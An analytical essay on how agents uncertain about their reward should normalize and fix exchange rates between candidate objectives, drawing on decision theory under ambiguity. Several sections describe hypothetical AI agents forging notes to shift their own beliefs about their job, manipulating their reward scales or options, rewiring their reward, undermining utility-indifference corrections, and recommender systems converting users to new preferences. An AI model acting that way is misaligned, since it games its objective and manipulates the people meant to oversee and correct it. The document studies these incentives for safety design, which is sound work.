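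The wristband acts as a scale here, since it determines what a drink is worth and the robot controls it. The counterfactual remedy rewards drinks for guests who would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. The robot then serves only people it believes to be adults. But the actual wristbands no longer determine the reward, so this method doesn't suit designers who want people to control the robot through real events. Armstrong and O'Rourke's alternative counts drinks only for guests whose identification the staff happen to check. That gives the staff real control, but it bases the serving reward on only one guest in a hundred.

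### Compensating the agent for a change of scale

Instead of preventing changes, a designer can make the agent indifferent to them. In Armstrong's 2015 proposal, an agent that switches from utility function $u$ to utility function $v$ also receives a one-time correction:

$$v - E(v \mid u \to v) + E(u \mid u \to u).$$

The middle term subtracts what the agent expects to gain under the new function. The last term adds what it would have expected to gain if the switch had failed and left it with the old function. On average, the agent neither gains nor loses from the switch, so it has no reason to cause or prevent it. Armstrong proves that the agent will act purely on $u$ before the switch and purely on $v$ afterwards.

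When applied to scales, the correction replaces the value under the new scales with the value the agent expected under the old ones. In the example with four options, B scores 1 after the removal but would have scored 0.5 under the old scales. The correction of −0.5 leaves a total of 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 available without the removal, so the agent keeps its options.

However, indifference does not make the agent's choices consistent. The household robot would still plan B at noon and choose C in the evening, but it would no longer keep the ingredients on the counter. In Case Two, an agent that foresaw its own change of plan would try to prevent it, but an indifferent agent would not give up anything to lock itself into going down. It values the future as if its scales will stay the same, so it expects to go down anyway. When the news arrives, it recalculates and follows the dominated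 plan.

Armstrong acknowledges that an indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. He also mentions concerns that it might not maintain the machinery that updates its values, or might build other agents without that machinery. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that an agent neither gains nor loses by deleting the correction. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which makes the correction more stable and probably leaves the behaviour unchanged.

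### When the agent can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes AI systems that change the people they serve. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and the first one he sees counts as −100. It also turns him into a believer, and each one after that counts as +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

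They compare eight objectives for such a system and find that each one either encourages undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. Five of them resemble rules for scales:

| Objective | Similar rule for scales | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the person's initial preferences | Fix the scales at the start | It can lock those preferences in |
| Satisfy preferences as they are at each moment | Recalculate at each choice | The system gains by making people easier to please |
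| Satisfy the person's final preferences | Use the scales held at the end | The system has even more freedom to manipulate |
| Satisfy the preferences people would have had without the system | Use counterfactual scales | It gives up any improvement the system could bring |
| Do at least as well as inaction by every possible preference | Avoid plans that every candidate ranks below inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

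The last objective also excludes any policy that another qualifying policy dominates. It would therefore rule out removing A and C in the earlier example, with no need for an exchange rate. But if inaction means option D, then A, B and C all qualify and the agent still has to choose among them.

The comparison is limited because Bob's preferences change, whereas the household robot's job was settled before anyone switched it on. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single standard of optimal behaviour exists for cases like Bob's. With a fixed exchange rate, the robot can still revise its belief about what its job is, but it can be locked into a poor judgment about how the jobs compare.

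Changes in a person's sense of what matters are harder to interpret. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who learn more about what they already wanted from people whose values change without their becoming better informed or more rational. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that the right technical response depends on the mechanism behind a change, which designers often do not know. If an owner starts saying that dinner matters more, the robot may have learned about a stable scale. But a month of good dinners may instead have changed the owner's scale, in which case the remark does not reveal the earlier one.

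*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent can rewire its own reward to a constant higher than any legitimate reward, the policy that maximizes its return will do so. Capping scores at 1, as min-max scaling does, does not remove the incentive to manipulate them, because the agent that removes A and C reaches that maximum by leaving only options on which the candidate reward functions agree.

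*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift people's preferences away from a baseline, in total and in any one step. Similar limits could apply to exchange rates. In Case Two with ε = 0.1, an agent that had to keep its rate between 1/2 and 2 could recalculate without following the dominated plan. But the right limits depend on the decision tree, and an agent could still gain by manipulating its scales within them.

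### Fixed scales and forged evidence

An agent with fixed scales can still manipulate its credences. Suppose the household robot keeps its noon rate of 5 and would believe any note about its job, including one it wrote itself. Its best plan, B, is worth 13.67 cleaning points at its present credences. If it were certain that its job was cooking, its best plan would be worth 4 × 5 = 20 points, and if it were certain that its job was cleaning, its best plan would also be worth 20. A robot that judges plans by its later credences therefore gains 6.33 points by forging a note, whichever job the note names. But if it writes "clean" and obeys, the true expected value is only 2/3 × 20 = 13.33, less than the 13.67 from plan B.

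Min-max normalization removes one motive for forgery, since it makes the best plan for each job worth the same. It also removes the agent's motive to avoid asking in the cake or death problem. If one cake and three deaths each score 1, an agent that foresees the answer "cake" gets 1 by asking and 0.5 by not asking.

With fixed scales, the two jobs can stop being equally rewarding when the options change. Suppose plan C becomes impossible in the afternoon. The best remaining plan for cleaning is B, which is worth 13, while the best plan for cooking is still worth 20. A robot that can forge notes now has a reason to write "cook". Recalculating the scales would make the jobs equally rewarding again, but it would also give the robot a reason to interfere with its options. To remove both incentives, a designer has to prevent the robot from controlling either the credences or the scales. One way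 is to make its job depend on what the owner would have written if nobody had switched the robot on.

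## How decision theory handles the same conflict under ambiguity

Economists have studied the conflict between dynamic consistency and separability in agents that know what they want but not how probable the outcomes are. An agent faces ambiguity when its evidence fits a set of probability distributions and gives it no reason to single one out. The economists' solutions also apply to scales, with most of the same drawbacks.

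### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays 1. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first makes sense only if that probability is below 1/3 and the second only if it is above 1/3.

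Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, allows both choices. The agent has a set of probability distributions, called priors, and judges each option by its lowest expected payoff under any of them. In Ellsberg's urn, every prior gives red a probability of 1/3 and black some probability $b$ between 0 and 2/3.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
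| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | $b$ | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − $b$ | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Now suppose that the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before choosing between red and black, and that a yellow ball pays 1 whichever colour the agent picks. The best plan is to bet on black if the ball isn't yellow. This plan amounts to a bet on black or yellow, which is worth 2/3, while planning to bet on red is worth only 1/3.

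The agent learns that the ball is not yellow. It applies Bayes' rule to every prior, and the probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + $b$), which lies between 1/3 and 1. The worst-case probability is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red. Before the announcement, having fewer black balls was offset by having more yellow ones, but ruling out yellow removed that offset.

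An agent that foresees this would pay up to 1/3 to avoid hearing the announcement. If it bets without hearing it, it can bet on black or yellow, which is worth 2/3. If it listens first, it will end up with the bet on red or yellow, which is worth 1/3.

Siniscalchi uses a similar urn to show why no way of updating can avoid the conflict. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the choice between red and black is the same whether yellow would have paid 1 or nothing. Separability therefore requires the same choice in both cases, and dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank its initial plans the same way. The agent must then prefer betting on red to betting on black exactly when it prefers betting on red or yellow to betting on black or yellow. Ellsberg's choices violate this requirement, which is an instance of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle that the ranking of two options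 should not depend on circumstances in which they have the same result.

The payoff on yellow plays the same role here as the messy dinner did for the household robot. The dinner could no longer happen, but it had helped determine which plan was best.

### Enlarging the set of priors

In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) keep both dynamic consistency and separability by restricting the sets of priors an agent may use. Each prior consists of probabilities for the possible announcements and probabilities for the colours after each announcement. A set of priors is rectangular if combining any announcement probabilities in the set with any later probabilities in the set always gives a prior that is also in the set. Working out the worst case step by step, from the last choice back to the first, then gives the same answer as working it out all at once. Epstein and Schneider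 prove that an agent whose preferences at every point in the tree are maxmin and depend only on what can still happen is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates every prior by Bayes' rule.

Ellsberg's set is not rectangular, because the single number $b$ determines both the probability $m$ that the ball isn't yellow and the probability $r$ that it is red if it isn't yellow. Each ranges from 1/3 to 1. The enlarged, rectangular set keeps these ranges but allows every combination of $m$ and $r$. A bet on black or yellow then wins with probability $1-mr$, which falls to 0 when $m$ and $r$ are both 1. A bet on red or yellow wins with probability $1-m(1-r)$, which is never less than 1/3.

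The agent therefore plans to bet on red and does so after the announcement. The agent is consistent, but its preference is now the reverse of the one the model was meant to explain, since a bet on black or yellow is worth 0 and a bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3. Its priors also allow the probability of red to be anything from 1/9 to 1, although it knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. Epstein and Schneider's own example has a narrower range of priors, from 1/6 to 1/2 for the colour corresponding to black, but the preference still reverses because black or yellow is worth 4/9 and red or yellow is worth 1/2.

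They accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this setting but defend it in others. Suppose a price moves up or down by one each day, and the agent thinks the chance of a rise is between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever happened earlier. These beliefs concern one step at a time, so they produce a rectangular set without any enlargement. Rectangularity also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. Ellsberg's original set would be rectangular if the announcement were about whether the ball is red.

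Other models of ambiguity face related restrictions. In the smooth model, the agent weighs its priors instead of considering only the worst one. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) finds that this model can satisfy both requirements only under a condition much like rectangularity. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) studies agents that compute the value of a stream of consumption from its value at the next step. Under a standard assumption about preferring better outcomes, these agents must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which means that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome does not change how cautious they are.

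For scales, the counterpart of a rectangular set is an exchange rate that does not depend on the options, such as one based on the cost of a robot's time or on what its owner would pay. Like the agent with a rectangular set, an agent with such a rate satisfies both requirements but gives up an attitude it started with. The urn agent gives up its preference for known odds, and the agent with a constant rate gives up the aim of giving every candidate equal influence whatever the options are. The loss seems smaller for scales, because the enlarged set of priors contradicts something the agent knows about the urn, whereas a constant exchange rate contradicts nothing if no true rate exists.

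### Letting the plan guide the update

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) preserves Ellsberg's choices and dynamic consistency by giving up separability. The agent may discard some of its priors after the news, and which ones it discards depends on the plan it adopted and the options it had. Of the priors it keeps, at least one that gives the plan its lowest expected utility must also leave the plan as the best way to continue.

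If yellow pays 1, the agent plans to bet on black, and the priors that support this plan make black at least as likely as red. After hearing "not yellow", the agent can keep only these priors, which now give black a probability between 1/2 and 2/3. Black is then worth 1/2 in the worst case and red 1/3, so the agent carries out its plan. If yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red and can keep only the priors that now give red a probability of at least 1/2. Red is then worth 1/2 in the worst case and black 0.

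Hanany and Klibanoff show that an agent can't avoid this dependence by always keeping the one prior that makes red and black equally likely. That prior supports both plans in the original problem, so they add a third option, which pays 19/36 if the ball is not yellow and the same as the other bets if it is. The option doesn't change the best plan in either case. But a plan to bet on black now survives only if the agent gives black a probability of at least 19/36, and a plan to bet on red survives only if the agent gives black at most 17/36, so no set of updated priors can support both plans.

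The method protects the plan but little else. If the agent keeps as many priors as the rule allows, its planned bet on black is worth 1/2 after the announcement, and so is tossing a coin to choose between red and black. The agent strictly preferred its plan before the announcement but is now indifferent. Discarding more priors would break this tie, but Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no update rule producing maxmin preferences can always prevent a strict preference for the plan from becoming indifference. No such rule can always preserve the ranking of the options the agent did not choose, either. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2009) extends their method to other models of ambiguity aversion and to models based on regret.

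The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent had already tied later beliefs to an initial plan in their work on robust control, a method for finding policies that do well even if the model behind them is somewhat wrong. As Epstein and Schneider describe it, the agent finds the plan that is best at the outset and the probabilities that are worst for it. The priors the agent still considers later depend on how far those probabilities depart from a reference model, given what has happened so far.

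Normalizing once over all the initial plans ties the scales to the starting point in the same way. Hanany and Klibanoff's method suggests a looser version. Once the messy dinner has dropped out, recalculation gives the robot a rate of 2.5 cleaning points per cooking point, but its noon plan of a smaller dinner stays best at any rate between about 4.7 and 6. The robot could recalculate and then, because 2.5 conflicts with its plan, raise the rate only to about 4.7. It would then be indifferent between its plan and cleaning the whole flat, much like the agent that is indifferent between black and the coin toss.

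Such a rate would reflect the robot's earlier decision rather than anything about cooking or cleaning. Two robots with the same evidence and the same three plans could use different rates only because one of them had once been able to make a mess. The same objection applies to the urn, since the announcement gives the agent no reason to discard the priors that make red more likely than black.

### Planning around the reversal

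In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz recommended that people who know their preferences will change should choose "the best plan among those that [they] will actually follow". Siniscalchi applies this rule, called consistent planning, to ambiguity. The agent keeps all its priors, updates each one and accepts that it will sometimes want to abandon its plan. It predicts what it will do at each later choice and treats anything else as unavailable.

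In Siniscalchi's example, a safe option is available only before the announcement. With Ellsberg's colours, this option pays 1/2 if the ball is red or black, and the same as the other bets if it is yellow. When yellow pays 1, the worst case is 2/3 for a plan to bet on black, 1/2 for the safe option and 1/3 for a plan to bet on red. The agent knows that it will bet on red if it waits, so it takes the safe option. When yellow pays nothing, the agent waits and bets on red, because the worst case is 1/3 for that plan and 1/6 for the safe option.

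Some economists describe this behaviour as a game between one person's several selves. Siniscalchi shows that a single person's initial preferences between decision trees can also explain it. If the agent would prefer to have its later bet restricted to black, but is indifferent between having both colours available and having only red, then it must expect to choose red if both are available.

An agent that recalculates its scales can also plan around its reversals, as the household robot does when it keeps the ingredients for the messy dinner on the counter. It doesn't need to change its scales to fit a plan. But planning ahead doesn't help when the agent has no earlier choice to make, as in Gustafsson's Case Two without the lock.

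### When free information hurts

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. If $V(a\mid h)$ is the expected value of action $a$ after news $h$, then

$$\sum_h P(h)\max_a V(a\mid h)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_h P(h)\,V(a\mid h).$$

The left side is the value of choosing after the news, and the right side is the value of choosing now. An agent that hears the news can ignore it and do what it would have done without it, so listening can't make it worse off. The household robot with fixed scales gained in this way from the chance of a note.

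The proof assumes that the later choice will be best by the agent's present standards. That fails for the agent with Ellsberg's urn, and Siniscalchi gives a more striking example. An agent must guess whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails, and wins 1 if it is right. It first sees a signal that says "heads" or "tails". Its set of priors contains the two below and every mixture of them. (Siniscalchi leaves the chance of each kind of error open; here it is 0.1.)

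| Signal and coin | Prior P | Prior Q |
|---|---|---|
| Signal heads, coin heads | 0.8 | 0 |
| Signal heads, coin tails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Signal tails, coin heads | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Signal tails, coin tails | 0 | 0.8 |

The signal is right 80% of the time under every prior. Suppose the signal is "heads". Under Q, a "heads" signal is always wrong, so the worst case for guessing heads is 0. The worst case for guessing tails is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, under P, so the agent guesses tails. It also guesses heads when the signal is "tails", so it always bets against the signal.

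On every prior, this plan wins with probability 0.2, while following the signal would win with probability 0.8. The agent in Case Two likewise ends up with a plan that is worse on both moral theories. The Ellsberg reversal is milder, because betting on red or yellow is the better plan if the urn contains few enough black balls.

Without the signal, either guess wins with probability 0.1 in the worst case. The signal is thus worth 0.7 to an agent that can commit to following it, but only 0.1 to an agent that can't. Siniscalchi concludes that an agent faces a trade-off between information and commitment, because learning something can mean losing control over how it will respond. In other problems the loss is large enough that the agent would prefer not to know.

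The economist Peter Wakker proved a kind of converse to Good's theorem in 1988. If an agent's preferences violate the independence condition of expected utility, and it chooses afresh after each piece of news, it would rather not have free information in some decision. Hanany and Klibanoff cite this result as a reason to want dynamic consistency. The result doesn't apply to their plan-dependent agent, because that agent does not choose afresh. The robot that preferred not to check whether the messy dinner was possible maximizes expected value afresh at each moment, but its scales change between moments, so Good's inequality no longer rules out a preference for avoiding free information.

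### Whether such reversals are irrational

Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that rational agents must satisfy the sure-thing principle, which would make Ellsberg's choices irrational. He assumed that an agent's behaviour in a decision tree depends only on the consequences available in it, and that the agent behaves within a branch as it would if the branch were the whole tree. An agent that meets these conditions in every possible tree must obey the sure-thing principle and, given a further assumption of continuity, maximize expected utility.

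Mark Machina replied in 1989 that the assumption about branches begs the question. If an agent cares about how its possible outcomes relate to one another, ignoring the outcomes that did not happen changes the decision. His example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another, pointing out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. She refuses because he has had his chance.

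The mother is dynamically consistent and violates separability, and few people would call her irrational. But her reason still applies after the toss, because she cares whether she allocated the treat fairly and the toss is part of how she allocated it. It is less clear what the agent at the urn still cares about after it learns that the ball isn't yellow, since it wanted black and yellow together as insurance and no longer has that insurance.

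In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd. If an agent sticks to its plan, its bet depends on what a yellow ball would have paid, which resembles caring about a sunk cost. If it instead plans around the reversals it expects to make, it may refuse free information. They suggest that people who make Ellsberg's choices are misapplying a habit that works well in ordinary life, where the person offering the bet may have rigged the odds.

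Sujoy Mukerji replies in *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* that many of these arguments do not apply to newer models of ambiguity, and that Ellsberg's urn is a poor place to look for people's reasons for caution. Siniscalchi answers the charge about information by arguing that turning down free information can be a form of commitment. The agent avoids a later choice it would regret by its present standards, much as someone might leave a credit card at home to avoid overspending. In a *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit the founders of the field with exposing real weaknesses in Bayesian methods, which do not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how agents should form one.

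A robot that keeps its noon scales is open to the sunk-cost objection, since it lets a lost option affect its choice. Whether it can answer as the mother does depends on why it normalized. If the purpose was to give each candidate equal influence, it can answer that the cleaning reward had equal influence at noon, when all four plans were open, and that fairness doesn't require rescaling after one of them closes. This answer assumes that candidates can suffer unfairness as children do, which Sepielli denied. A robot whose scales rest on a shared good doesn't need this answer, because the lost option never affected its exchange rate.

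### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is the rule for deciding without definite probabilities that most resembles normalization, because it also evaluates an option by comparing it with the others available. An option's regret in a given state of the world is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff. The agent chooses the option whose greatest regret is smallest.

Suppose a stallholder doesn't know whether the afternoon will be dry or wet. She can sell sandwiches, soup or umbrellas, but she must order umbrellas by noon.

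| | Dry | Wet | Greatest regret, counting umbrellas | Greatest regret without umbrellas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiches | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Soup | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Umbrellas | 0 | 8 | 5 | |

In the morning, her best plan is to order no umbrellas and sell soup. After noon, if she measures regret only against what she can still sell, she switches to sandwiches, even though she has learned nothing about the weather. Her choice reverses because an option she was never going to choose has dropped out of the comparison set, just as the messy dinner did.

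Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, ask whether the menu should include forgone opportunities. They report that earlier work on regret over time, such as Hayashi (2011), left them out. If the menu includes them, the stallholder sticks with soup, but separability is lost. Halpern and Leung also explain some familiar patterns of behaviour as attempts to minimize regret over opportunities already lost. In an earlier paper, *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), they consider an agent that reasons backwards from its last choice and has already ruled out some plans because it knows it won't follow them. They think it could justifiably measure regret against all the plans or only against those it might follow. An agent that foresees recalculating its scales could justifiably use either comparison set too.

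*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) derives a form of minimax regret that is dynamically consistent for someone who observes data and then acts. The rule measures regret against the original menu throughout. The ranking of two actions after one observation does not depend on the regrets that would have followed a different observation, so a kind of sure-thing principle holds for regrets instead of payoffs.

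When a candidate reward function is min-max normalized, the gap between a plan's score and the top score of 1 equals the plan's regret under that candidate divided by the worst plan's regret. An agent that maximizes expected min-max score therefore minimizes expected regret, with each candidate's regrets rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

But the two rules depend on the menu for different reasons. With a single set of probabilities and no rescaling, minimizing expected regret ranks options as expected utility does, because the best available payoff is the same for every option and drops out of the comparison. The stallholder's choices depend on the menu because she considers only her greatest regret, whereas the robot averages over its candidates but divides by the spread. The robot could avoid reversals by keeping the divisor constant, while the stallholder would have to keep counting the lost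 umbrellas when she calculates regret, or find probabilities for the weather.

### Why a scale is not a belief

A set of priors represents what an agent believes about the world, and evidence can narrow that set. If the agent could draw balls from Ellsberg's urn and put them back, it would gradually learn how many are black. The range of $b$ would shrink, and the conflict between the agent's plan and its later choice would eventually disappear. But experience would not narrow the range of an exchange rate that is only a convention. If evidence does bear on the rate, the agent can treat the rate as a learned scale, and no conflict arises.

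The agent at the urn also has an excuse for reversing its plan that the robot doesn't have. The agent is cautious because of what it doesn't know, and it reverses after learning something about the ball, whereas the robot reverses without any such news.

An agent might still treat its exchange rate as ambiguous by keeping a range of rates and judging each plan by its lowest value across that range. Suppose the robot has credence 1/3 in cooking and considers any rate between 2 and 8 cleaning points per cooking point. The four plans score 4, 3, 0 and 4 on cooking, so the lowest rate gives every plan its worst case, and the robot cleans the whole flat. But its designer could have expressed the same cooking preferences as shortfalls from the best plan, with scores of 0, −1, −4 and 0. The highest rate then gives the worst case, and the robot cooks a full dinner and wipes up. Ellsberg's bets avoid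 this problem because they all pay in one currency, so adding a coin to every payoff adds one coin to every worst case.

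## Whether the starting point deserves its authority

An agent that fixes its scales has to do so at a particular time. If it computes them from the plans available then, its later choices depend on when it started and on options that are no longer available.

Suppose a gardening robot is unsure whether its owner wants vegetables or flowers. Its credence is 0.4 in vegetables and 0.6 in flowers, and on Monday it has three options:

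| Option | Vegetable reward | Flower reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plant beans in the empty bed | 10 | 0 |
| Plant roses in the empty bed | 0 | 10 |
| Spray the whole garden with weedkiller | 0 | −20 |

On Monday night the owner throws the weedkiller away. If the robot computed min-max scales on Monday, the spreads were 10 for vegetables and 30 for flowers, so a vegetable point is worth three flower points. If the owner didn't switch it on until Tuesday, both spreads were 10, so a vegetable point is worth one flower point. Beans are the better choice whenever a vegetable point is worth more than 1.5 flower points. On Wednesday the robot therefore plants beans if it started on Monday and roses if it started on Tuesday, although its credences and options are the same in both cases.

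The robot is dynamically consistent whichever day it started, and neither choice is dominated. The consistency proof works for any constant, so it gives no reason to prefer Monday's rate to Tuesday's. People can also manipulate the starting date, since anyone in the house who prefers roses can tilt the robot towards roses by leaving it in its box for a day.

### Resolute choice

An agent chooses resolutely if it adopts a plan at the start and carries it out even when it no longer looks best. Gustafsson considers this as a way for someone who follows their favourite theory to avoid dominated plans, but he raises two objections. First, such a person would adopt the plan their favourite theory ranks highest and keep to it even after getting evidence for the other theory, and ignoring moral evidence doesn't seem conscientious. Second, he sees no reason why a plan's expected value, calculated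 earlier, should have special significance later.

The objection about evidence is weak against an agent that keeps its old scales but still updates its credences. If the gardening robot keeps Monday's rate of 3 and finds a catalogue with the roses circled, it raises its credence in flowers, and it will plant roses once that credence passes 3/4. Its original plan already allowed for such evidence. It needs resolve to keep the old scales, but not to carry out the plan, because the plan still ranks best by the robot's own weighted sum. However, it does not respond to evidence about the exchange rate, such as a remark from the owner, unless its designer let it learn the scale.

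Edward McClennen defended resolute choice on practical grounds in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). An agent that knows it will reconsider at every step has to sacrifice something to restrain its later self or settle for a plan that it will follow. An agent that can carry out its best plan avoids both losses, so it does better by the standards it had when it planned. A resolute household robot, for example, would have no reason to give up a third of a cleaning point to prevent its own change of plan.

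This is a good reason for a designer to build robots that keep their scales. It is less clearly a reason for the robot to keep its own on Wednesday, when it could plant roses and lose nothing by the standards it would adopt if it started afresh. McClennen's argument also gives no reason to prefer an earlier starting point, because a robot that keeps Tuesday's rate avoids the same losses as one that keeps Monday's.

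### Rates that never depended on the options

The robot that started on Monday violates separability, since it plants beans only because of weedkiller that is now in the bin. The violation comes from how it computed its rate, not from keeping that rate constant.

A constant rate based on what the owner would pay, for example, satisfies both dynamic consistency and separability because it never depends on the options. A rate of 2 that the manufacturer set for no reason would also satisfy both. The number would be arbitrary, but the weedkiller wouldn't affect the choice, and nobody would have to explain why Monday matters.

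Gustafsson concedes that separability may look less plausible to someone who rejects consequentialism, and he stipulates that the theories in his examples are consequentialist. Under a theory that gives weight to fairness or kept promises, an agent can have reasons to consider the past, as the mother did when she refused to toss her coin again. But the theory's own scores would include those reasons, and they would not justify letting the weedkiller determine how much vegetables matter compared with flowers.

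### Weighting options by a prior

In their broad version of variance normalization, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use a fundamental prior, which never changes and weights every set of options the agent might face. This prior offers a starting point that precedes any particular list of options.

In the garden, let $q$ be the prior probability that weedkiller is among the options. With weedkiller, the variances are 22.2 for vegetables and 155.6 for flowers, and without it both are 25. The robot averages each variance over the two cases, with weight $q$ on the first, and its exchange rate is the square root of the ratio of the flower average to the vegetable average. If $q$ is 1/2, the rate is about 1.96 and the robot plants beans. If $q$ is 1/10, the rate is about 1.24 and it plants roses. The choice switches when $q$ is about 23%. The starting day no longer matters, but the choice now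 depends on how likely the weedkiller seemed before the robot knew anything.

According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, this prior is a brute psychological fact on a subjective view of probability, while on an objective view facts constrain it. For a robot, someone has to write the prior down. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also discuss the objection that people have different priors, so the normalization already varies from person to person and might as well vary from decision to decision. They reply that varying it over time causes additional trouble with plans. That supports keeping each agent's prior constant, but two agents with different priors would still compare the same theories differently, which would be odd if normalization were supposed to reveal how the theories really compare.

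Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on the priors they once had, and he likens this to the problem with resolute choice. He also cites Pivato (2022), who complains in the book review *Moral Uncertainty, by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord* that nothing motivates or justifies the probability measure, which is there only because the theory needs it.

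A Bayesian could answer that today's credences also depend on old priors, and few people find that absurd. But evidence gradually outweighs a prior over facts, while nothing the agent learns changes the weights in its scales. A robot that has searched a thousand sheds without finding any weedkiller would still use $q=1/2$. Pivato's complaint is harder to answer, because the wish for constant scales is a reason to keep the weights fixed, but not a reason to choose these particular weights.

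The prior does solve the technical problem of keeping the variance the same when an option is split into equivalent ones. If the robot replaces "plant roses" with "plant red roses" and "plant white roses", and every candidate scores them alike, the two replacements share the original weight. Gustafsson objects that adding a duplicate to the available options can still change the variance, because the duplicate has its own weight. This counts against the narrow version, which uses only the options in the present decision. The broad version already covers every option the agent might face, so making one of them available does not change the variance.

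### Duplicate options and irrelevant observations

Armstrong tested the normalization rules on duplicates in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He asks whether removing a policy that every candidate scores exactly like another one changes the scales. Min-max passes because the best and worst scores stay where they were. The other rules fail, since a duplicate shifts the average. If the gardening robot had found a second, equally good variety of rose on Monday, its exchange rates would have changed as follows, with equal weights on the options:

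| Rule | One variety of rose | Two varieties |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 3 | 3 |
| Mean-max | 2 | 1.33 |
| Variance | 2.65 | 2.83 |

Under mean-max normalization, the second variety takes the rate below 1.5, so the robot plants roses instead of beans.

Armstrong's other test concerns observations that don't affect any candidate's scores. In this test, an agent will learn which of several worlds it is in before it acts, and two of those worlds differ only in ways that don't affect the scores. To pass, a method must give the same scales whether the agent counts those two worlds separately or as one. Min-max and mean-max pass, but variance normalization fails.

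Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be dry or wet. If it is dry, the robot can water the beans for 8 vegetable points or do nothing. If it is wet, it can drain the bean bed for 6 vegetable points or shelter the roses for 8 flower points. Across the four possible plans, the standard deviations of expected points are 2.5 for vegetables and 2 for flowers, so a flower point is worth 1.25 vegetable points. With credence 0.65 in vegetables, the robot will drain the bean bed if it is wet.

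Now suppose that on a wet day the robot will see either a robin or a sparrow before it acts, with even odds. It can act differently after each bird, so there are eight plans. Many of them mix the two wet-day actions, which pulls the scores towards the middle. The standard deviations fall to 2.26 for vegetables and 1.41 for flowers. The flower figure falls more because all the variation in flower scores comes from the wet day. A flower point is now worth 1.60 vegetable points, and the robot will save the roses whichever bird it sees.

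The best, worst and average scores avoid this problem because each is a weighted sum of the corresponding scores in the separate worlds. If two identical worlds have probabilities $a$ and $b$ and the score has variance $v$ in each, the pair contributes $(a^2+b^2)v$ to the variance of the plans' scores. Merging them into a single world would increase that contribution to $(a+b)^2v$.

Armstrong considers this a serious worry, since an agent could no longer ignore irrelevant facts. It would have to consider whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder than expected, or what colour of ink someone used in a proposal. The problem is worst for scales computed at the first node, because the initial plans can depend on everything the agent will ever observe. Min-max passes both tests, but it lets a single terrible option, such as the weedkiller, set a whole scale.

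### Time-slice rationality and changing selves

The dispute about Monday's scale is part of a wider one about whether a person's attitudes at one time place any rational demands on their attitudes at another. Brian Hedden argues that they don't, and calls his view time-slice rationality. *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman's review of Hedden's book, sets out the book's two central claims. Synchronicity is the claim that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. Impartiality is the claim that, when you work out how you ought to be now, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

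On this view, the robot on Wednesday should treat Monday's scale as if another robot had used it. Monday's figure may be evidence about the true exchange rate, if one exists, but if the figure is only a convention, it is evidence of nothing. Hedden also replaces conditionalization with a norm about which credences a person's present evidence supports, so he would reject any defence of fixed scales that treats them as a counterpart to conditionalization.

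But time-slice rationality doesn't favour recalculation either. A robot that works out its rate afresh each morning from what the owner would pay gets the same rate every day without deferring to its past, so it satisfies Synchronicity and is dynamically consistent. Hedden's view therefore undermines the authority of a rate whose only merit is that the robot adopted it earlier.

*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues, against Hedden, that rationality requires agents to fill in the details of their partial plans, and so includes at least one norm connecting different times. If a robot has decided to plant something edible, for instance, it should then choose a crop. This norm gives an earlier decision some authority, but much less than it would need to fix permanently how the robot compares its candidate rewards.

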